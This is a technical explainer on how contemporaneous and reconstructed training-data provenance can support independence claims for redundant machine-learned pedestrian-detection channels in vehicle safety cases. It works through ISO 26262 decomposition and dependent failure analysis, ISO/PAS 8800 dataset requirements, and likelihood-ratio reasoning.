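# Reconstructed and contemporaneous data provenance as evidence of independence in safety cases

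## Independence claims between learned channels and the two kinds of data evidence

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a road vehicle, the manufacturer writes the argument and an assessor judges whether the evidence supports it. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which are built around a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft set no single performance figure for a vehicle to reach, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),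 so a great deal depends on the quality of the argument.

Some of these arguments rely on redundancy, where a designer installs two components that do the same safety job so that one can still do it if the other fails. Components produced by machine learning are called learned channels. If both components are learned channels, the safety case needs an independence claim, which states that no single cause, including shared data, is likely to make both fail together. To test the part of this claim about data, an assessor needs data provenance, which is information on where the data came from, who held it, and how people changed and used it.

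### Why designers use two channels

Two independent channels make a demanding safety target easier to demonstrate. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) used German road deaths in 2019 to estimate how many labelled camera frames a manufacturer would need to prove by direct testing that a perception system beats human drivers. Their most favourable assumptions gave 1.5 trillion frames. With two independent channels, the figure dropped to 52.2 million, because the probability that both fail is then the product of their separate probabilities. If the system may fail once in 100 million frames, each channel may fail once in 10,000.

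Even a weak link between the channels removes most of this benefit. Where each channel fails with a small probability *p*, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation

probability that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

With *p* at one in 10,000 and *ρ* at zero, both channels fail together once in 100 million frames. Raising *ρ* to 0.01 makes joint failures about a hundred times more frequent, or about one in a million frames, because the first term is now much larger than the second. In the paper's favourable scenario, the testing requirement rises back to 36.9 billion frames.

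Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving by measurement that the correlation between channels is low enough takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation is zero. Developers therefore have a strong reason to base their argument for independence on how they designed and built the channels, including the history of the training data.

### ASILs and the inheritance rule

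ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers using it classify each hazardous event by the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation and people's ability to control it. From this they derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (most strict), which sets how strict the development requirements and safety measures must be. QM, for "quality management", is below A, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the standard, expressly excludes it from the ASILs.

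Developing a component to ASIL D is expensive, and the standard offers a way to lower the burden. In ASIL decomposition a designer splits one safety requirement between sufficiently independent elements, each of which may then carry a lower ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011) permits three splits of an ASIL D requirement:

- B(D) plus B(D)
- C(D) plus A(D)
- D(D) plus QM(D)

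The letter in parentheses in a rating such as B(D) is the ASIL of the original safety goal. Each element must satisfy the initial requirement by itself, so two channels that each detect half the pedestrians would not qualify. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both the redundant requirements and the elements inherit the initial ASIL. If the independence claim fails for a B(D) plus B(D) split, the developer therefore has two channels built to ASIL B that must each meet ASIL D.

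The splits and the inheritance rule above follow the 2011 edition, which ISO withdrew in December 2018. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* keeps decomposition in clause 5 under the same title, and the 2018 vocabulary still makes sufficient independence part of the definition. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which appeared four months after the second edition, restates the inheritance rule in very similar terms, so the rule seems to have survived the revision, though the paper does not name the edition it uses. For a live safety case, the assessor should cite clause 5 from the 2018 text and watch for a third edition, because the comment period on a working draft closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO project data.

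*ASIL Decomposition* (2013) stresses that decomposition concerns systematic failures. It does not change the requirements for random hardware failures. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, such as a wrong label in a training set. The 2011 text also warns against homogeneous redundancy, such as two copies of the same software. Duplication alone does not justify a lower ASIL, because both copies contain the same mistakes. The developer must first show, by an analysis of dependent failures, that sufficient independence exists or that the common causes lead to a safe state.

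### How shared labels produce joint failures

ISO calls failures dependent when they are not statistically independent, that is, when the probability of their occurring together differs from the product of their separate probabilities:

*P*(A and B) ≠ *P*(A) × *P*(B)

Dependent failures include common cause failures, in which one event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. Independence in the standard's sense rules out both wherever they could violate a safety requirement. The certification company exida explains that the related term "freedom from interference" covers only cascading failures. A developer who has shown that neither channel can disturb the other therefore still needs to rule out common cause failures to show independence.

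Training data can produce a common cause failure even when the channels are not connected in the vehicle. Suppose the annotators of a street-scene dataset leave out pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars. Training adjusts each network to match the labels, so a network is penalized for reporting a half-hidden pedestrian. Two networks trained on these scenes both learn to ignore such pedestrians, even if their designs differ, and neither channel responds when a child steps out from between two parked cars.

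In ISO's vocabulary, the shared scenes are a coupling factor, a common characteristic that creates dependence between failures, and the annotators' omission is the root cause. The failure would be cascading if, for example, channel B searched only the parts of the image that channel A had already flagged.

Label errors are common enough for this to matter. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) used several pretrained image models to examine the KITTI driving dataset and found 1,195 mislabelled objects, of which the best single model found only 655. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which combined the research literature with evidence from the automotive industry, concluded that annotation errors are systemic. Systemic errors are more worrying than random ones, from which two networks have little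 reason to learn the same thing. A mistaken labelling convention recurs wherever annotators apply it and gives every network trained on the result the same blind spot.

Physical separation does not solve this problem. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a driverless freight train with two detection channels on separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. Bad weather could still corrupt both images, but according to the analysis, at least one channel should detect this and raise a fault. The remaining possible source of dependence was that the two channels might evaluate images in a similar way. Buying the second channel from another vendor may not help either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), writing about models that generate and test software, observes that two vendors' models can still share public training data.

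Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their failures. The correlation was 0.71 when both networks in a pair learned from the same images and 0.58 when each learned from its own half of them. Using a different architecture or different starting weights barely changed the correlation. On a second dataset, of small colour photographs, separate data lowered it from 0.73 to 0.66.

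Of the factors the experimenters varied, the data had the largest effect, but pairs with separate data were still far from independent. Their lower correlation left the rate of joint failure almost unchanged because the individual networks were less accurate, at 89.65 per cent against 91.17 per cent. The published figures imply that both networks misread about 6.5 per cent of the letters in either arrangement, compared with about 1 per cent if their failures had been independent. These are toy images, and the percentages do not carry over to pedestrian detection. But the results are reason enough for an assessor to treat proof of separate datasets as removing one cause of joint failure, and to look for other evidence that the channels fail independently.

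### Two kinds of data evidence

In a hypothetical case, a developer builds two pedestrian-detection channels, A and B, which share an ASIL D requirement decomposed as B(D) plus B(D). The developer trained channel A on 1,000,000 camera frames and channel B on 800,000. Collection records survive for all of channel A's frames and 600,000 of channel B's, but not for the other 200,000, which came from an outside vendor.

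| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Training frames | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Frames with collection records | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Vendor frames without records | 0 | 200,000 |

The vendor frames make up a quarter of channel B's training data. They may have come from streets that channel A's cars never visited. The vendor may equally have bought them from a company that also supplied channel A, or sent both sets to the same annotators. The channels could also share data in other ways. The assessor has to decide whether any sharing is material, meaning large enough to defeat the independence claim. The developer and assessor need to set that threshold before anyone checks for sharing.

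The developer can offer contemporaneous records for the 600,000 documented frames, meaning records made when the data was collected, labelled or used. One such record might be a log entry that a test driver's computer wrote on the evening of a drive, listing the car, the date, the route, the camera's serial number and a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file changes the hash. The assessor can recompute the hash to confirm that the frame in the training set matches the one logged. The hash cannot show that the route was entered correctly or that the log is as old as its date implies.

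The developer can offer only reconstructed provenance for the vendor's 200,000 frames, an account of origin or overlap inferred later from surviving datasets, metadata or models. An engineer might compute a visual fingerprint for each vendor frame, designed to change little under cropping or recompression, and compare it with the fingerprints of channel A's million frames. If the search returns no matches, that result is only as reliable as the search's detection recall, the fraction of shared items it finds. Even if the two datasets share no images, the same annotators could have mislabelled both.

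The two kinds of evidence also differ in timing. The test driver's log predates the dispute over independence, and whoever set it up probably had no stake in the answer. The engineer runs the fingerprint search when the safety case already needs it to find no overlap, and chooses the method and matching threshold knowing this. Reconstruction can still expose overlap that a carelessly kept log missed, because it searches the actual files. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, the companion specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, both bear on how much weight such late evidence can carry.

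### Weighing a finding with the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio gives an assessor a common measure for comparing findings as different as a log entry and a failed search for duplicates. It is the probability of the finding if the channels materially share data, divided by its probability if they do not. A ratio above 1 is evidence of sharing and so counts against the independence claim, a ratio below 1 supports the claim, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

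The ratio acts on odds. A 20 per cent probability of material sharing corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, one chance for against four chances against. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those the assessor held before the finding, and the posterior odds those to hold after it.

In this example, the prior odds that the channels materially share data are 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 per cent, and an overlap search finds no material overlap. The example assumes, purely for the arithmetic, that the search would find none 30 per cent of the time if the channels did materially share data, and 90 per cent of the time if they did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 12 and the probability to about 8 per cent. If the search had found overlap, the ratio would have been 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7, and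 the probability would have risen to about 64 per cent.

The two conditional probabilities cause most of the difficulty. A developer can make a clean report more likely by using a weak search, but a weak search returns clean reports whether or not the channels share data, so the ratio of the two probabilities moves towards 1. An assessor also cannot multiply the ratios of several findings as if each were new evidence. If a vendor's letter and a spreadsheet both repeat one employee's recollection, the second adds almost nothing to the first.

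The same reasoning applies to the missing vendor logs in the invented case. If the vendor routinely deletes logs after a year, it would have deleted these either way, so their absence, though it may look suspicious, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The assessor is left with the prior odds for those 200,000 frames and needs some other finding to shift them.

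## What the safety standards require, and how they treat evidence made after development

The developer runs the fingerprint search on the vendor's 200,000 frames after development, when the safety case already depends on the result. ISO 26262 governs how the developer analyses dependence between the two channels, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the data used to develop them. Other provisions, written mostly for reused software, set requirements for products that lack the expected development records.

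Only part of this material is binding. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement that a developer must meet to claim conformity. Notes, examples and informative annexes explain the requirements without adding to them. Guidance papers by engineers and academics are commentary, and an assessor should object if a safety case cites one as a requirement.

### Dependent failure analysis

Clause 7 of ISO 26262-9 contains the requirements for dependent failure analysis. The developer must use this analysis to show that channels A and B are independent enough for the B(D) plus B(D) split.

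The developer first looks for dependent failure initiators, which are root causes that could make both channels fail, and for the coupling factors through which they act. The developer usually starts from existing safety analyses. A fault tree, for instance, traces a dangerous failure back to its possible causes, and any cause that appears in the branches of both channels is a candidate initiator. Annex C, which is informative, lists classes of coupling factor, including shared resources, shared information inputs, components of identical type and systematic coupling. Shared training data fits best under systematic coupling, because a single human error during development ends up in both channels.

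The developer then judges whether each candidate is plausible, meaning that a reasonably foreseeable cause could bring it about. The judgement is qualitative, with no probability threshold. A common source and a common annotation team are both plausible for the vendor's 200,000 frames, and the developer cannot rule them out without the logs. Under clause 7, the developer must deal with a plausible cause even if the assessor cannot prove it occurred.

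For each plausible cause, the developer must define measures that prevent it, control its effects or weaken the coupling. A new team could relabel the vendor's frames, which would remove annotation errors the channels share. A radar that triggers braking for any obstacle ahead could limit the harm when both networks miss a pedestrian. The developer could also retrain channel B without the vendor's frames, which would remove this link but leave the channel with a quarter less data.

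Finally, the developer verifies the analysis and the measures. If the safety case states that engineers removed the vendor's frames, someone can compare the hashes of the files in the final training run with a list of the removed files. Clause 7 does not specify when the developer must produce the supporting evidence, so a later overlap search is admissible. The search still has to show that sharing is implausible, which it cannot do if it misses most shared frames.

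### Confirmation measures

ISO 26262-2 requires people other than the developers of a work product to check it, and calls these checks confirmation measures. A confirmation review checks whether an important work product, such as the dependent failure analysis or the safety case, meets the standard. A functional safety audit examines whether the project carried out the processes it had committed to. A functional safety assessment evaluates whether the finished item achieves functional safety.

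The standard grades the reviewer's independence from I0 to I3:

- At I0 the review is only a recommendation, but anyone who performs it must be a different person from the author.
- At I1 the review is mandatory, again by a different person.
- At I2 the reviewer must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior.
- At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

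A dependent failure analysis for ASIL D needs a reviewer at I3. The highest ASIL among the item's safety goals determines the required level of independence, so the developer still needs an I3 reviewer even if each channel is built to ASIL B.

This helps with one weakness of reconstructed provenance, which is that the engineer who runs the search also chooses the method and the matching threshold. A reviewer at I3 has less to lose from an unwelcome result and can ask for a second run with a looser threshold. But the reviewer works from the same surviving files as the engineer and cannot recover the vendor's logs.

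### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data

ISO 26262 predates the widespread use of machine learning in cars, and its text on software assumes that people write the code. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to fill this gap. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues when a full International Standard is not yet ready. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough.

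Clause 11 covers data. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates its normative requirements in a guide for the British standards body BSI. The developer must:

- define a lifecycle for the datasets that covers their gathering, creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance;
- design that lifecycle so that the dataset can change when safety requirements change or when weaknesses appear after deployment;
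- identify the safety properties of the data and use them in the different phases;
- analyse the dataset for insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures;
- ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements.

Four work products follow: the lifecycle, evidence for the outputs of each defined phase, evidence for the safety analyses, and a specification of the dataset requirements. The test driver's log would fit naturally as evidence for the output of the gathering phase. The developer has no such record from that phase for the vendor's frames and would have to offer other evidence.

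Traceability here means linking one document to another, which is narrower than an assessor might expect. For example, *Channel B shall detect half-hidden pedestrians* might lead to *the training set shall contain at least 20,000 labelled half-hidden pedestrians*. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), a commentary, describes the link as running in both directions. A developer could build every such link for the vendor's frames without knowing which car recorded them, so conformity with this requirement is weak evidence that anyone knows where the data came from.

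Many dataset requirements concern the contents of the files, which a developer can check at any time. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, and the check shows that 1,500 images missed annotation. The developer could run the same check on the vendor's frames years later without weakening the evidence. But facts about custody, such as who else bought the recordings, may not be recoverable from the files.

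The required safety analysis is the more promising place to look for sharing between channels, because it has to identify root causes. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, discuss four established methods for it. One is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a process can go wrong and trace the consequences. They note that it can miss interactions between failures. An engineer who analyzes channel A's and channel B's datasets separately could record "annotators omit half-hidden pedestrians" in both tables without noticing that the same annotators labeled both datasets. A fault tree with both channels under one top event is more likely to reveal this overlap.

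### The nine dataset properties

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800 and state what evidence they looked for under each one when surveying published datasets and tools. The property names in the table come from ISO/PAS 8800, and the descriptions are the paper's commentary.

| Property | Evidence that Abbaspour and colleagues looked for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Annotation rules, quality checks or measured label error |
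| Completeness | Coverage targets or checks for missing metadata |
| Correctness | Signs that the data match the real-world phenomenon |
| Independence | Rules for splitting data, and analysis of leakage or overlap |
| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors |
| Representativeness | Analysis of bias relative to the intended operating conditions |
| Temporality | Attention to ageing, drift, updates and versions |
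| Traceability | Reproducible artefacts from which others can reconstruct how the dataset was used |
| Verifiability | Objective evaluation procedures and machine-checkable evidence |

Temporality concerns the age of the data. For example, street scenes from 2015 contain few electric scooters, and a network trained on them may handle scooters badly. Temporality does not require the developer to make records when collecting the data, so a safety case cannot cite it to show a preference for contemporaneous records. Traceability, as the paper describes it, is closer to data provenance than the requirement to link documents is.

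Abbaspour and colleagues explain independence as preventing information from leaking between datasets through their sources or collection methods. They also call the problem "dataset leakage". Their typical example of a violation is putting neighbouring frames of one video into both the training set and the test set. The network is then tested on nearly the same images it was trained on, which inflates its test score. Leakage can also occur without near-identical frames. The paper cites research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose recordings often revisit the same places across training, validation and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets geographically, the measured performance of mapping methods dropped significantly.

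Leakage of this kind makes one channel look better than it is. Sharing data between channels is a different problem, because each channel's test score can be accurate even when both channels fail on the same pedestrian. Suppose a developer trains channels A and B on the same frames and tests each on recordings from another city. Neither channel's test data overlaps with its training data, but both channels have the same training data.

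Hawkins's worked example follows the same pattern. Its network recognises traffic signs in a vehicle with several parallel information channels. The example sets five data requirements, on matters such as the camera, the country of the signs and the balance between sign types. None requires a comparison between the network's data and the data behind another channel.

A developer may still reasonably apply the independence property across redundant channels, since two channels might also share sources and collection methods. But this extends ISO/PAS 8800, and the safety case must justify the extension by explaining why overlap between two training sets matters and how much of it is material. The duty to show independence between the channels comes from ISO 26262-9, so the developer should connect the data evidence to the dependent failure analysis and should not present conformity with ISO/PAS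 8800 as proof of independence.

A developer who trains on public data also cannot rely on the publishers for evidence of independence. Abbaspour and colleagues examined nine datasets, simulators, studies and tools, and found explicit evidence of traceability for all nine but explicit evidence of independence for only one, a study whose purpose was to measure leakage. Of the four real-world driving datasets in the survey, KITTI had partial evidence of independence, and nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X had none. These ratings concern leakage between the parts of a dataset. Evidence about overlap with another company's training data would be even harder to find.

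The traffic-sign example also contains a source of shared data that would not appear in a record of new images. Its developers use about 52,000 images from German roads, but they start from a network that had been used in the perception system of an autonomous truck, because this saves time and computing. The truck's training data therefore influences the new network. If a second channel started from the same truck network, both channels would be influenced by that data even if their new images were entirely separate. Hawkins recommends a development log that records such choices and the reasons for them, and an assessor should ask to see the log for each channel.

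### Clauses on evidence and on evaluating the argument

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument, with about a page each on categories of evidence (8.5.2), the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments (8.6), and the evaluation of the argument (8.7). According to the introduction, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project. A developer who relies on a fingerprint search has to explain in the safety case why this search, on these frames, supports the independence claim, because naming the category of evidence it belongs to does not establish its value.

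An informative annex gives an example of such an argument. In the August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), part of this annex covers assurance claim points, which are marked steps in an argument to which the developer attaches a separate justification for trusting them. The draft has examples for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence. For the vendor's frames, the assumption might be that the vendor's description of its sources is honest. The inference would be that the channels do not materially share data because the search found no matches, and the item of evidence would be the search report. The inference could be weak even if the report is accurate, for instance if the same annotators labelled different images for both channels.

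### Reused software and ISO/PAS 8926

Vehicle makers often want to use software, such as an operating system, that was written years earlier for another purpose. The development records that ISO 26262 expects may not exist. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (ISO/PAS 8926, 2024) provides a way to accept such software, and it is the closest published match to the problem with the vendor's frames. It defines provenance as "information regarding the origins, custody and ownership of a software and its associated data".

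The developer must classify the software on two scales. The provenance scale measures the uncertainty that comes from the way the software was developed:

- P1 applies when there is evidence that the supplier followed an appropriate national or international standard, or another functional safety standard.
- P2 applies when the evidence has gaps, but the developer judges that the resulting risk is low enough or that mitigation can make it manageable.
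- P3 applies in all other cases.

C1 on the complexity scale means that none of the chosen measures indicates high complexity, C2 means that complexity is high but acceptable, and C3 covers all other cases. The two ratings together determine what the developer must do.

| Provenance | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Class I | Class II, or Class I if the development evidence is strong enough | Class II |
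| P2 | Class I, or Class II if the gaps call for extra safety activities | Class II | Class II |
| P3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

For Class I, the developer qualifies the software under clause 12 of ISO 26262-8, the ordinary procedure for reused software components. For Class II, the developer must plan additional work to evaluate whether the software is suitable and to verify its use. Poor records therefore lead to more work on the product. The specification advises against using the software in only one case, when poor records coincide with unmanageable complexity. A non-binding note suggests starting from a conservative judgement when the uncertainty is unclear. Another allows confirmation measures on the ratings themselves.

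One Class II requirement explicitly calls for reconstruction. If the available design information is not enough to evaluate the effects of using the software, the developer *shall* analyse the software's architecture retrospectively and identify its parts. In this binding clause, ISO accepts an account made after development in place of a missing design document.

The vendor's frames would rate P3 by analogy, because nobody can show how the vendor collected them. The analogy is limited, because an engineer can work out the structure of source code by reading it but cannot tell from a street photograph which companies bought it. The complexity scale does not apply either, because the specification's example measures include the number of lines of code and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program), and a folder of images has neither.

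More fundamentally, the ratings express the chance that one element contains systematic faults, so they don't measure independence, which is a relation between two elements. A vendor with flawless processes and complete records would earn P1 even if it had sold the same frames to the suppliers of both channels.

### Proven in use

If an item or element has run in the field for long enough without trouble, Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 allows the developer to use that service history in place of some of the usual development evidence. The developer must also show that the new use is close enough to the old one, that the product stayed under configuration and change management, and that field monitoring would have revealed problems. Any change since the service period needs its own analysis.

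The amount of service is demanding. For ASIL D, the rate of observable incidents must lie below one in a billion hours. An observable incident is a failure, reported to the manufacturer and caused by the product, that could lead to the violation of a safety goal. The standard asks for 70 per cent confidence in the rate. If incidents occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The developer needs enough hours to bring this probability down to 30 per cent:

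e^(−*λT*) = 0.3, so *T* ≈ 1.2 ÷ *λ*

With *λ* at one per billion hours, *T* is 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would need four years to accumulate that. For ASIL B the permitted rate is ten times higher, so the period is ten times shorter.

When data records are lost, service history can still show how well a channel works on the road, whatever its training data, but it can miss failures in redundant channels. If channel B misses a pedestrian and channel A responds, the car brakes and nobody reports an incident, so B's history makes it look more reliable than it is. The developer could log every disagreement between the channels, but when both miss the same pedestrian they agree, so the log omits the failures that matter most to the independence claim.

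A long enough record for the complete two-channel system would include those joint failures, provided that the manufacturer learned of them. But that record would support the system's safety directly, so the developer would hardly need the independence claim. Gottschalk and colleagues found the same problem in measuring the correlation between channels. A developer who retrains a channel on new data every few months also changes its behaviour each time, and would have to show that the hours recorded before retraining still count.

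### Route 3S in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electronic systems, and ISO 26262 is derived from it. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software and offers three ways to justify a reused element. Route 1S requires that the supplier developed the element in compliance with the standard, and Route 2S requires a sufficient service history. Route 3S, titled assessment of non-compliant development, is for elements that meet neither requirement.

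Route 3S replaces the missing process with a thorough examination of the product. The developer must:

- specify what the element has to do in its new application, as precisely as for newly written software;
- document the design well enough to show that it meets that specification;
- provide evidence of systematic verification and validation, with documented testing and review of all parts of the design and code;
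- identify all credible failure mechanisms and put suitable mitigation in place;
- show that functions the new system does not need cannot compromise its safety.

The justification holds only for applications that respect the assumptions in the element's safety manual.

For the vendor's frames, reviewing all parts would mean inspecting 200,000 images and their labels, which is expensive but possible. Reviewers could label the half-hidden pedestrians that the original annotators left out, and channel B could then learn from the corrected data. This would remove a root cause of joint failure even if nobody had found out where the frames came from. It would not address scenes that both channels have in common, because a sharp, relevant and correctly labelled image could also be in channel A's training set, and someone reviewing only the vendor's frames could not detect that.

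### Whether any standard sets a weight for reconstructed lineage

None of these provisions sets a weight for reconstructed data lineage, whether as a percentage, a likelihood ratio or a fixed discount against contemporaneous records. A developer who claims that a standard prescribes a particular discount should be able to cite the clause. ISO/PAS 8926 comes nearest with its P1 to P3 ratings, but these classify software development processes and determine how much further work the developer does. The figures in the proven-in-use clause apply to hours of service. ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to set a fixed weight because it states that it leaves the argument to each project.

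ISO 26262 does regulate the software that performs reconstruction. Under clause 11 of ISO 26262-8, a developer classifies each software tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and by how likely the developer is to notice the malfunction. An overlap search that wrongly reports no shared frames fails to detect an error, and other checks may not reveal the mistake, so the developer may have to qualify the tool before relying on it. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a clause on confidence in tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. The scope ISO published for that document excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods, as many image-matching tools do.

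Qualifying a tool does not show how well its method works. A search program may run exactly as designed and still miss every frame that the vendor cropped heavily. The assessor therefore needs evidence of the search's detection recall as well as evidence that the program runs correctly.

### The state of the revisions in late 2026

A third edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is in preparation. The draft of Part 8, whose scope still includes the proven-in-use argument, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so voting runs into January 2027. Part 6, on software development, has also reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Part 9 is further behind, and the last step ISO records for it is the second working draft of March 2026.

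ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and plans to replace it with a series of full International Standards. On 7 October 2026, it registered a new project for the first, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts. ISO says Part 2 will contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, and later parts will contain more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. These outlines do not mention data provenance or redundant channels.

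Two technical reports have been under way since 2 June 2026. One will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, according to ISO. The other, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could be a suitable place for advice on how much weight to give reconstructed evidence. Technical reports do not set requirements, so developers and assessors would not have to follow that advice.

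The new edition of ISO 26262 may not apply to the two hypothetical channels, because the draft of Part 8 exempts systems and components that are already in development when the edition appears. The draft does cover alterations to systems already released for production, and it has the developer tailor the safety lifecycle to the alteration. If the developer releases the channels and later retrains channel B on new data, the assessor will need to decide whether the retraining is an alteration under the new edition.

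## Breaking the independence claim into checkable parts

If the developer writes that channels A and B "were trained on independent data", an assessor cannot tell whether the channels' training sets share no files, whether the data came from different cities, or whether different people labelled the images. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. Clause 7 of ISO 26262-9 requires the developer to deal with each plausible common cause, so the developer should replace that statement with narrower claims, each about one thing the channels might share.

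### Seven claims in place of one

Identical files are the simplest kind of overlap between two training sets, but ruling them out is only weak evidence of independence. A test car that records ten frames a second in slow traffic produces neighbouring frames that look almost alike but have different hashes. If those frames are split between the sets, both networks can be trained on the same few seconds of road without sharing a file. Two cars may also record the same junction months apart, with the same confusing poster on the bus shelter.

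Other shared causes come from what people and software did with the images. An auto-labelling model drafts labels for human annotators to correct or accept. A synthetic-data generator renders artificial scenes or alters real ones. Pretrained weights are the numerical settings a network learned in earlier training, which developers use as the starting point for a new network.

The table gives the best case for each claim, in which the records are complete and honest and the datasets have survived.

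| What A and B might share | What a contemporaneous record could show | What reconstruction could see |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files | Hash of every file in each training set | Every exact match |
| Neighbouring frames | Recording number and time of each frame | Most close visual matches, fewer after heavy editing |
| Places or drives | Car, date and route | Location data left in the files, or recognisable landmarks |
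| Labelling vendor or guidelines | Contracts, dated instructions and the team for each batch | Similar omissions or box styles, which have other explanations |
| Auto-labelling model | Model version, and which labels people changed | Recurring quirks in the labels, if the suspected model is available for comparison |
| Synthetic-data generator | Software version, settings and source material | Repeated objects or textures |
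| Pretrained weights | Source and hash of the starting weights | Nothing in the datasets, though the trained networks may resemble each other |

For the vendor's 200,000 frames, a search could largely settle the claims about files and neighbouring frames, but it would provide little evidence about who labelled the frames. A safety case that lists the claims separately shows which ones still lack evidence, so the developer can address them one at a time.

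The traffic-sign detector in Hawkins's guide shows how a generator could become a common cause. Its developers had too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones, using generative AI for the rain and glare. If a second team used the same generator on its own photographs, both networks would learn the same artificial rain, but a comparison of the files would find no match.

### Why labelling leaves little trace

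A finished label usually consists of a class name and box coordinates. The file does not include the annotators' instructions, their employer or their supervisor's answers to their questions.

Some instructions can be recognised from the boxes. Hawkins's example requires each box to enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part, and an engineer could recognise this rule years later from boxes that extend over leaves. But an instruction to skip pedestrians who are more than half hidden produces only missing boxes. Careless annotators or another vendor with a similar rule would leave the same gaps. Finding such gaps in both training sets is therefore almost as probable without a shared vendor as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

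Staffing is even harder to reconstruct. Two vendors with different names may pass work to the same subcontractor, or an annotator may change employers and keep the same habits. Hawkins notes that labelling errors become more likely as a team grows and its members' practices vary. The team's size and training therefore matter, but they are hard to infer from the boxes.

The developer can partly work around this by testing for the effect. A new team labels a random sample from both training sets under new instructions, and the developer uses these labels to compare what the original annotators left out. If A's annotators left out 40 per cent of half-hidden pedestrians and B's left out 2 per cent, the networks have not learned the same omission to the same degree, even if one vendor employed both groups. If both groups left out 40 per cent, there is a common cause even if the vendors had no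 contact.

### A shared ancestor outside both training sets

A training set does not show whether a network started from pretrained weights. Hawkins's developers could reuse the autonomous truck's network because the two vehicles encounter similar scenes, so its weights were already close to the ones they wanted. This should concern an assessor, because the new network may keep some of the truck network's blind spots.

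Suppose a supplier builds a second sign detector from the same truck network and trains it on 50,000 images from French roads, while the first detector's new images came from German roads. An engineer compares the two final training sets and correctly reports that they share no files, streets or annotators, because neither set contains the truck's images. If the truck's images included few signs at night, both detectors could be weak at night for the same reason.

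In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) identify three situations that can produce correlated errors. One is the use of a shared foundation model, a large general network that developers adapt to their own tasks. They report substantial correlations, but for foundation models they define correlation by whether the average performance of the adapted models rises and falls together. This is relevant to inherited weaknesses but does not give the rate at which two detectors would miss the same sign.

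The claim about data should therefore cover the data used to train the starting weights and any earlier weights they came from, back to a randomly initialised network or the point where the records end. It should also cover the data used to train any auto-labelling model. If a model learned from channel A's labels and then labelled channel B's frames, A's annotators influenced B without seeing its images.

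### Setting the threshold for material sharing

Some shared data is harmless. Two large training sets may both contain a few pictures of the same well-known roundabout without making the networks fail together. How much shared data matters depends on how much dependence between failures the safety case allows.

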